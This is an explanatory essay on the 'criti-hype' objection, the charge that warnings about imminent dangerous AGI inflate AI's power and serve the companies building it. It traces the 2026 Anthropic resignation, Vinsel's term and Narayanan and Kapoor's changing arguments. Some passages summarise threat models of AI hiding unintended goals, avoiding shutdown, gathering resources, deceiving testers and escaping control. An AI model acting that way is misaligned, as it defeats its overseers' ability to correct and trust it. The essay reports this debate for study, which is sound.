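# The criti-hype objection to warnings that dangerous AGI is near

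## What criti-hype means and how the charge reached AI safety

The criti-hype objection is the argument that warnings that artificial intelligence will soon become catastrophically dangerous make AI look more powerful than it is, and that the companies building it profit from that impression. The warnings mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, although definitions vary. Some concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 with many technologies in mind. Since 2023, when open letters from AI researchers and executives brought the warnings to wide public attention, critics of the industry have directed the objection at AI safety in particular.

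### The resignation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and explained why on X. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years in research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. His post accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and, anticipating an objection, added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reported his claim that executives and senior researchers speak soberly to the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

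Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly backed Coxon. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Coxon's post passed 110 million views within days. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, counted more than 150 million by the afternoon of September 10.

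Little of this was new. Fortune (2026) found at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same, and attributed the different reaction to the post's reach and a more receptive public. Axios compared Hubinger's figure with older ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates are not directly comparable, because Amodei's wording could cover disasters short of extinction and only Hubinger's has a date. None of them resembles a measured failure rate. Axios explained that people inside a laboratory can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people outside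 hear it as they would a 10% chance of an aeroplane crashing.

Many readers took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous slip by Anthropic's communications staff or deliberate fear marketing weeks before the company's planned stock market listing. Others argued over whether it was true. The news site Zeteo ran an essay by Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks the threat is real and urgent, and a day later, one by the technology critic Paris Marx. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of escaping AI and civilisational disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the resignation had precedents and that the shocking part was the replies from people who still worked at the company.

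### Vinsel's essay

Hype is promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence available at the time supports. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a 2024 paper on hype among AI researchers, uses a similar definition that covers any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) instead quotes a definition of hype as the misrepresentation and "overinflation" of what AI can do. Under the first two definitions, a forecast can be hype when it is made and still come true, but if hype means inflation, the forecast has to be exaggerated.

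Forecasts about AGI are especially hard to judge on either definition. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coined "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change so distant and vaguely dated that nobody can check them yet. On this account, deep hype can hold attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which leads to disappointment fairly soon.

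Vinsel's essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, was about people who criticise the promises made for new technologies. He defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, quotes his explanation of how it arises. Entrepreneurs, publicity offices and other boosters announce that some technology will soon transform society, and they dwell on the benefits. Vinsel's examples include AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering and cryptocurrencies. The critic keeps the forecast of extraordinary change but replaces the benefits with harms. Vinsel wrote that it is as if such critics "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". They share the boosters' premise that the technology works and will spread as its sellers say, and they don't examine it.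 A reader who trusts the critic may therefore end up believing more in the product.

Academics were among Vinsel's main targets. Since at least the 1990s, he argued, university researchers have won substantial grants to study the social and moral aspects of one "emerging technology" after another, and many, though not all, repeated or exaggerated the industry's most dramatic promises. He returned to the theme in a 2024 essay. Neil Selwyn, an education scholar at Monash University, summarised it in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* as arguing that critical researchers are drawn to technologies that barely exist, because the topics are stimulating and bring citations, book contracts and funding, and that they neglect the dull systems that hurt people now. Selwyn added examples from schools, where scholars have written at length about emotion-detecting AI that hardly any classroom uses. In the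 terms of innovation research, these critics overlook diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention.

The best-known case concerns advertising. Shoshana Zuboff, the scholar of "surveillance capitalism", and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, argue that the large platforms can change how people think and act. Taylor Owen, host of the podcast Machines Like Us, said they were convinced that the companies had built a kind of super-weapon, and he agreed with much of Zuboff's argument. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist, disagreed. He cited the critique of surveillance capitalism as an example of criti-hype on his blog Pluralistic in February 2021, because it accepts the advertising industry's boasts about how well it persuades people.

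Doctorow made the same complaint in Pluralistic in April 2022 about a speech in which Barack Obama blamed algorithms for radicalising people. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium for that supposed power, so a former president who vouches for it helps them sell advertising. Doctorow offered evidence that the power is small. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no fall in sales. When Facebook tried to raise turnout among 61 million users in an American election, it gained about 280,000 votes, less than half of one per cent. The complaint against Obama depends on this evidence, because if the platforms really had been able to control minds, his warning would have been sound even though it helped their sales.

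Criti-hype can also misdirect the law. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) studied systems that are claimed to do what no system can, such as reading criminality from a face, and cautioned campaigners against criti-hype. Debating whether an emotion detector is fair to every group risks conceding that it detects emotions. A better detector then seems the natural remedy, even though the evidence may be a reason not to use one.

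### From credulous critics to confessing sellers

In all these cases the critic is outside the industry and believes too many of its claims. At first, scholars used the term only in this sense. Raji and colleagues, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), credited Vinsel with the point that even critics of a technology often hype it by exaggerating its dangers.

Many writers in 2026 use the term differently, for criticism that comes from the sellers of the technology themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) defined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), quoted Vinsel's own definition and applied it to an industry that says its product could wipe out humanity.

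That use is nearly as old as the word. Doctorow's post of February 2021 also mocked technologists who confess to being evil geniuses as a way of claiming genius, and AI scientists who advertise their systems by predicting mass unemployment. Vice's undated introduction to a podcast episode with Vinsel listed AI among the things that could ruin everyone, or so people say "when they're selling something".

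The change of target alters what a critic has to show. In Vinsel's account, academics believed sellers' claims too readily, partly because of grants, and a critic could answer them by checking those claims. AI researchers who warn about AI have worked with the systems themselves, so credulity is a weaker explanation, and critics tend to accuse them of self-interest or self-importance instead. It is disputed whether inside knowledge makes a warning more believable. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, since most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. Many people who warn of catastrophe also have no AI product to sell, so an argument about sellers who warn about their own products does not apply to them, though Vinsel's original argument might.

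### The two sides and the claims they dispute

Safety advocates are researchers and campaigners, inside and outside AI companies, who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Their central concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument, which owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts with the claim that an AI system can become very capable without acquiring good goals. Training might leave it with a goal that nobody intended. The system would then have reason to hide that goal, avoid being switched off and gather resources, and it might succeed if it were more capable than people. Many advocates also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further.

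Their opponents are a looser group. Some are AI ethics scholars, who study the present social harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. Others are journalists and activists who object to the industry's power, or computer scientists, notably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt its forecasts. Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), found their arguments mainly in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, with hardly any scholarly work that developed them systematically.

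This dispute often mixes two kinds of claim. A risk claim is that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm if it is built, whatever the date. A timeline claim is about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and a short timeline means within a few years. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, made a risk claim without a date when he wrote that superintelligence built without more robust alignment would probably escape human control permanently. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade combines a risk claim with a short timeline.

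Hubinger's figure also combines a view of how soon superintelligence will arrive with a view of how dangerous it will be. If AI can cause extinction only once superintelligence exists, the probability of extinction by AI within ten years is the probability that superintelligence arrives in that time, multiplied by the probability that it then kills everyone before the ten years are up. A 50% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of extinction after it give 10%. Someone who agrees with Hubinger about the danger but not the date could keep the 20% and put the chance of arrival at only 5%, which gives 1%.

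### Five assertions in one objection

Critics who call a warning criti-hype may be asserting up to five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Assertion about the warning | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| It is exaggerated | What AI can do and how fast it improves, set against what the warning claims |
| It raises belief in AI's power | Surveys and experiments with people who hear such warnings |
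| It brings the industry money or favourable rules | Records of investment, sales, lobbying and legislation |
| People issue it for that reason | What they stand to gain, what they give up and what they say in private |
| It distracts from present harms | Attention, funding and regulation for those harms as warnings spread |

"Favourable rules" here include those produced by regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for instance by backing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

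The first four assertions are often made together, but any of them can be false while others are true. An accurate warning can help sell a product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that the danger and the rewards of a stock market listing can both be real, since accurate news that a product is dangerously powerful is still news that it is powerful. An exaggerated warning can also fail to persuade. Jones complained that constant alarms leave citizens suspicious and unable to tell a catastrophe from the run-up to a share sale. If that is right, the alarms are poor advertising, at least to the general public, though investors may respond differently.

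Belief in AI's power can also cost the industry money. Readers who called Hubinger's post a gaffe assumed it would hurt Anthropic. In the same week, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. A legislator who believed the warnings would have good reason to vote for the ban.

Of the four, motive is the hardest to establish and the most easily confused with effect. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That is good evidence against a financial motive, but his warning could still have helped the valuation, and Serazio counted it as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, then asked why a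 company would approve such a statement from a senior employee. An employee's sincerity does not answer that question, because the company may have its own reasons for approving the statement.

The fifth assertion, the distraction argument, is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from present harms. It could be true even if a warning were accurate, sincere and bad for business, because attention is limited. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics scholar, questioned in June 2023 how much serious attention existential worries deserve. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta builds AI, and AI companies can have their own reasons to want the public to worry about something other than extinction.

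## Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Since 2023, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor, and Sayash Kapoor, who did doctoral research there, have argued against alarm about imminent AI catastrophe, but their reasons have changed. At first they said that those raising the alarm exaggerated what AI could do. By 2025 they were willing to assume that AI would become far more capable, but argued that it would still change society slowly and stay under human control.

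### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training language models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. More than 1,000 researchers, technologists and public figures soon signed it. They asked whether people should automate away all jobs, develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or let machines flood the media with propaganda.

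Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI, but complained that in each case the signatories had replaced a harm people were already suffering with a speculative future one.

On propaganda, they answered that the hard part of disinformation is spreading it, not writing it. Openly available models had been able to write it for some time, and Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no prominent campaign that used one. They worried more about people trusting chatbots that produce plausible text without regard to truth. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

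On jobs, the signatories had cited OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Much of the excitement about GPT-4 came from its scores on exams written for people, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought showed little about its usefulness at work. They called this "an example of criti-hype" because the signatories criticised careless deployment but portrayed AI as much more powerful than it was, which made the companies look like "creators of otherworldly tools". Meanwhile, companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying for it, and the workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.

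Narayanan and Kapoor used "criti-hype" in Vinsel's original sense and applied it to the passage about jobs, where the evidence was a company's report on its own model. In later essays, they make the case in other terms.

Narayanan and Kapoor were less dismissive of long-term danger than their title suggests. They recognised a need to think about it, but said that "sci-fi worries" had drawn resources away from security problems that required no advance in AI. Users had already got nearly every chatbot to reveal confidential details, and a hacked AI assistant could leak personal data or help a worm to spread. Narayanan also accused people of diverting attention deliberately. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, he called the signatories' questions "valid long-term concerns" that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms".

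Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the proposed remedy was wrong. The signatories treated AI like nuclear technology or human cloning, which governments can contain because few people can do the work. But language models cost orders of magnitude less to build, the know-how was already widespread, and a four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA ran on a 2020 laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred product safety and consumer protection rules suited to each use of AI.

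Narayanan wrote on Mastodon that the letter "only fuels AI hype" and "plays right into the hands of the companies it seeks to regulate". He and Kapoor thought it helped the companies partly by flattering them and partly by giving them an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had cited the danger of misuse as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4, and they expected more fear to lead to more locked-down models. They offered no evidence about investment or sales. A pause at GPT-4's level would also have halted OpenAI while its rivals caught up, which makes it hard to see the letter as a favour to the company. Nor does a low opinion of GPT-4 answer a worry about its successors, since the signatories were asking what nonhuman minds might "eventually" do.

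### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Leaders of the AI industry signed it. Narayanan wrote a reply with the philosopher Seth Lazar and with Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai. Kapoor was not an author.

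Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They did not accuse the signatories of overrating the technology, and they accepted that the year's leap in capability had perhaps made a future rogue system more likely. In their view, if the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated. But they suspected that most signatories thought the danger depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, in which case harms already under way should come first.

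They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They thought history suggests that the greatest danger comes from people who use a technology to gather wealth and power. The executives who had signed were well placed to do that, and the regulations they proposed would strengthen their position.

The choice the authors offered leaves out anyone who thinks the danger is some years away and that the precautions will take as long to prepare. The first half of that choice is more awkward for someone like Hubinger, who sees a substantial chance of extinction within ten years and still works at Anthropic, than it was for signatories with no date in mind. By resigning, Coxon did part of what the three authors said such a person should do.

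### Why they reject extinction probabilities

In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give no weight to forecasters' estimates of existential risk from AI when making public decisions. They did not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they argued that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's guess does not provide one. They knew of only three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic, and they thought each failed.

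An inductive estimate rests on past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps a forecaster judge whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things the forecaster needs to know.

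A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the danger arises. Astronomers can estimate the probability of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as energy rises, and can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. No comparable theory links computing power to AGI, let alone to loss of control. Some researchers have assumed that AGI will need about as much computation as the human brain, but that amount is itself uncertain.

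Narayanan and Kapoor called the remaining kind of estimate, subjective probability, "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main example was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and which they considered the best exercise of its kind. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The expert forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

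Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They illustrated this with two hypothetical forecasters. F always reports the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and F's advantage on those questions is slight. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, F's average lead is of the order of 0.01², or one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck moves the scores by far more than that, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead. Under the Brier score, which grades by squared error, it would take about a trillion.

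These figures overstate the difficulty because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, all about events less than 1% likely, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. But the missing reference class is the deeper problem, because skill at forecasting a thousand other rare events would be evidence about AI extinction only if those events resembled it in some relevant way.

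Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates run high. People often enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The logarithmic rule also encourages higher estimates, since a forecaster's score can never recover from giving 0% to something that then happens, but barely drops after giving 1% to something that doesn't. They did not measure any of these effects. They also declined to discuss why estimates might be too low because, they argued, people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

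A reader objected beneath the essay that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know that restricting AI development would probably increase it, as they said they would argue in a later essay. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended probabilities as one policy tool among several, partly because they let people see who has predicted AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this view than they seem, because they accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record.

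The essay supports a version of the hype charge that does not depend on what AI can do. If hype means claiming more than the evidence supports, then anyone who presents a 10% chance of extinction as a finding is engaging in hype, whether the true risk is large or small. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that such figures convey much, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called her own estimate of 15% optimistic, but they thought an optimistic estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

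### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By calling AI normal, they meant that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, that its largest effects will take decades, and that past technologies are a good guide to it. They presented this as the most likely course of events and gave no probabilities.

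The argument depends on a chain of steps between a discovery and its effects. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt them. Diffusion follows as use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adjust. Each step can only happen so fast, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects.

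Safety concerns slow the development and use of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help give early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor had also catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars improved through repeated practice and feedback, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess in a matter of hours. The cars took more than twenty years because a car cannot safely make millions of mistakes on a public road.

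Elsewhere the limit is how fast people and organisations change. For almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw early signs of the same pattern in AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of those users used it infrequently, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

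Narayanan and Kapoor later attributed much of the hype to people confusing methods with applications. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, but people read them as forecasts of economic change. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates, which showed that it could retrieve and apply legal knowledge, a part of a lawyer's work that is easy to test. This criticism resembles their 2023 point about exam results but no longer depends on AI being weak, because a system could pass every available test and still take decades to change the legal profession.

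Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately against catastrophe by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people get most of their power from tools and that AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but deny that power must grow with them, because people decide what a system may do and can restrict its access, monitor it and build in automatic stops. They also argue that an AI that took orders so literally as to be dangerous would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it large ones.

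That last argument does not cover a system that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that researchers had already seen some deception in leading models, and called it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They expected AI to help detect it, and wanted defences, such as better computer security, that would work whatever the source of an attack. They classed catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They left military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces are among the organisations most likely to give dangerous powers to a machine.

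### The quarrel over self-improvement

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and reaches superintelligence within a few years. Readers treated the two works as rivals. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and published a clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They first addressed readers who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They wrote that these readers had misunderstood. Their thesis was not that capabilities would "hit a wall", so a weak product did not support it and a breakthrough the next day would not count against it.

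Narayanan and Kapoor also praised a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, forecast what AI would look like by 2026. They called its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but thought he had been wrong about the effects on society, which he conceded. This fits their theory that inventions are easier to predict than their consequences. It also means that a forecast of rapid technical progress, which many people in 2021 would have dismissed as hype, turned out to be largely right.

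Alexander, best known as a blogger, had answered the original essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thought the whole disagreement depended on recursive self-improvement, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it. If AI can take over the work of improving AI, he argued, the slow history of electricity is a poor guide, because electricity could not improve itself.

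Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had not addressed their argument. They replied that most of what slows AI down is external: regulation, experiments that take time, and organisations that change slowly. A system could not remove those obstacles by improving its own design, they argued, so self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. They also thought, as of September 2025, that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving it.

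The two sides also misunderstood each other about human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in their essay that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes. In the passage they quote, Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded getting the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is no reason to expect people to be near any such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that they had never treated ability as biological. They meant the ability of a modern forecaster with polls, training and computers, not that of a savanna-dweller brought to the present.

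Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Alexander was attacking a claim about brains when theirs was about brains with tools. But his doubt still applies, because tools do not guarantee that people get close to the limit either. The choice of tools also matters. A contest between AI and a team with simple software is a clear test. If the team may also use the most advanced AI, it can always match that AI by copying its answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor say people do in chess. The useful question is then whether the people add anything.

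Narayanan and Kapoor's own footnote gives Alexander some support on self-improvement. They wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that self-improvement is not a crux for them. In 2026 they moved closer to his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. But he said he was "not particularly losing sleep over it" and maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

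By November they had founded a research organisation, STABL, with the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, and measuring progress towards self-improvement was first on its agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they saw a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI had advanced rapidly, and open-ended work. In their first trials, leading AI agents produced research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the trials as early evidence from two case studies. They plan to repeat them with newer models. A version of the thesis that depends on such results is easier to test than the 2025 version, which no breakthrough was supposed to affect.

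### What is left of the hype charge

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor present AI Snake Oil as a project about dubious and harmful products already in use, and its successor as more forward-looking, rather than describing the change as a retreat. Their account has some merit, because a person can consistently think that a sepsis predictor is worthless and that AI will one day transform medicine. But the pause letter was about the future, and in 2023 they answered it mainly by saying that its signatories overrated existing AI. Watters (2026), a critic of education technology, also noticed the shift and stressed in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI "normal" is very different rhetoric.

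Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that AI will become enormously capable, so on their present view that prediction alone is not hype. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told his audience in July. They also can't easily complain that warnings make AI look too important, because they compare it to electricity and the industrial revolution. An investor who believed them would still have good reason to buy shares in AI companies, though perhaps not to expect a quick return.

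Narayanan and Kapoor still dispute how quickly AI is spreading. In the guide they criticized a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than earlier services. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Such figures are evidence against claims that AI is already transforming the economy, whether made by people selling AI or by people warning about it. They are much weaker evidence against warnings about what a few laboratories might build, since a dangerous system would not need 100 million users.

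Narayanan and Kapoor also still make Vinsel's original complaint, though they no longer use his word for it. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues observed that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a belief in technological determinism, the view that a sufficiently capable AI will transform society by itself and overcome every obstacle. The executives conclude that AI will deliver a century of progress in a few years, while the critics conclude that slowing it down is the only way to be safe. This is the pattern Vinsel described, but the shared belief is now a theory about how technology affects society. People can reach it by argument, as Alexander did, without relying on company publicity, and it is not false just because people selling AI also hold it.

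The accusation that the warnings help the companies has changed in a similar way. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor treated their opponents as sincere, calling Alexander's reply a good-faith effort and working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what they agreed about. They worried that measures against superintelligence, above all limits on who may have powerful AI, would concentrate it in a few large firms and so worsen the dangers they consider most likely, such as inequality and abuse of power. They took the same position in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to a commentator who found AI's economic effects normal so far but thought its emerging capabilities justified restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and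 recover from harm. They had conceded in 2025 that spreading powerful AI widely makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but that if they are wrong about that, it could help to release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

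## The case from AI ethics scholars and critics of the industry

By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had largely dropped the accusation that warnings about AI help the companies that build it. Other critics have made it central to their case, and they offer several explanations of how the warnings help. Some think a frightening product looks valuable. Others blame the language people use about machines, the belief that AGI is inevitable, or officials and journalists who readily repeat what the industry tells them.

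The best known of these critics are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They host a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), they describe hype as praise for something that people are told they must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out. They think it does harm when someone oversells an automated system, other people rely on it, and somebody gets hurt. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition system had matched his driving licence to footage of another man. Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026),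 Branko Marcetic similarly blames overstatement for the use of unready AI in war and health care.

The sellers in these cases had promised that their products worked, and none of the cases involved a warning of catastrophe. To connect such harms to AI safety, critics have to show that predictions of disaster raise expectations of AI as such promises do.

### Danger as proof of power

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, explains how such warnings might help AI companies. The companies are spending enormous sums without a proven way of earning them back, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Serazio argues that they can recover the money only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives, and that people will do so only if they think it is extraordinarily good. Serazio reasons that anything powerful enough to end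 civilisation "can surely handle some work emails", so a warning that AI could do so gives people a reason to think it is that good.

He points out that the 2023 pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That order fits his theory, but the money might have come anyway because of ChatGPT's success. He has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. The themes he found include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He concludes that companies must make an unpopular and literally artificial product seem authentic. But this evidence fits awkwardly with his thesis, because companies seem to prefer reassuring people to frightening them when they pay for the advertising and control every word of it.

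Companies may tell investors something different from what they tell households. Bender and Hanna have investors in mind when they write that false comparisons between computers and brains inspire awe, which brings in money. They think worst-case stories borrowed from films such as *The Matrix* also make the engineers look "powerful—if not godlike". Other critics emphasise publicity. Paris Marx thinks the companies' effect on the environment is a greater threat than the rogue AI described in headlines, and doubts that the industry can be trusted to say where its technology is heading. Jones argues that companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the press coverage that frightening predictions bring them. This is the most modest version of the argument, since free publicity can be useful even if it doesn't convince any reader that AI is good at everyday tasks such as email.

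The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks the criti-hype objection misunderstands selling. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman for a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but also paralyses the family that owns it, with a 2 to 25% chance of something worse. Nobody would buy one. The comparison fits households better than investors, who might gladly own shares in a product that puts other people out of work. Cory Doctorow thinks AI companies are offering investors such a product. In a speech quoted by Willison (2025), he described the promise as an AI that can do your job, so that your boss can fire you, keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. If he is right, investors are paying for saved wages, and a prediction of mass unemployment advertises AI much more directly than a prediction of extinction does.

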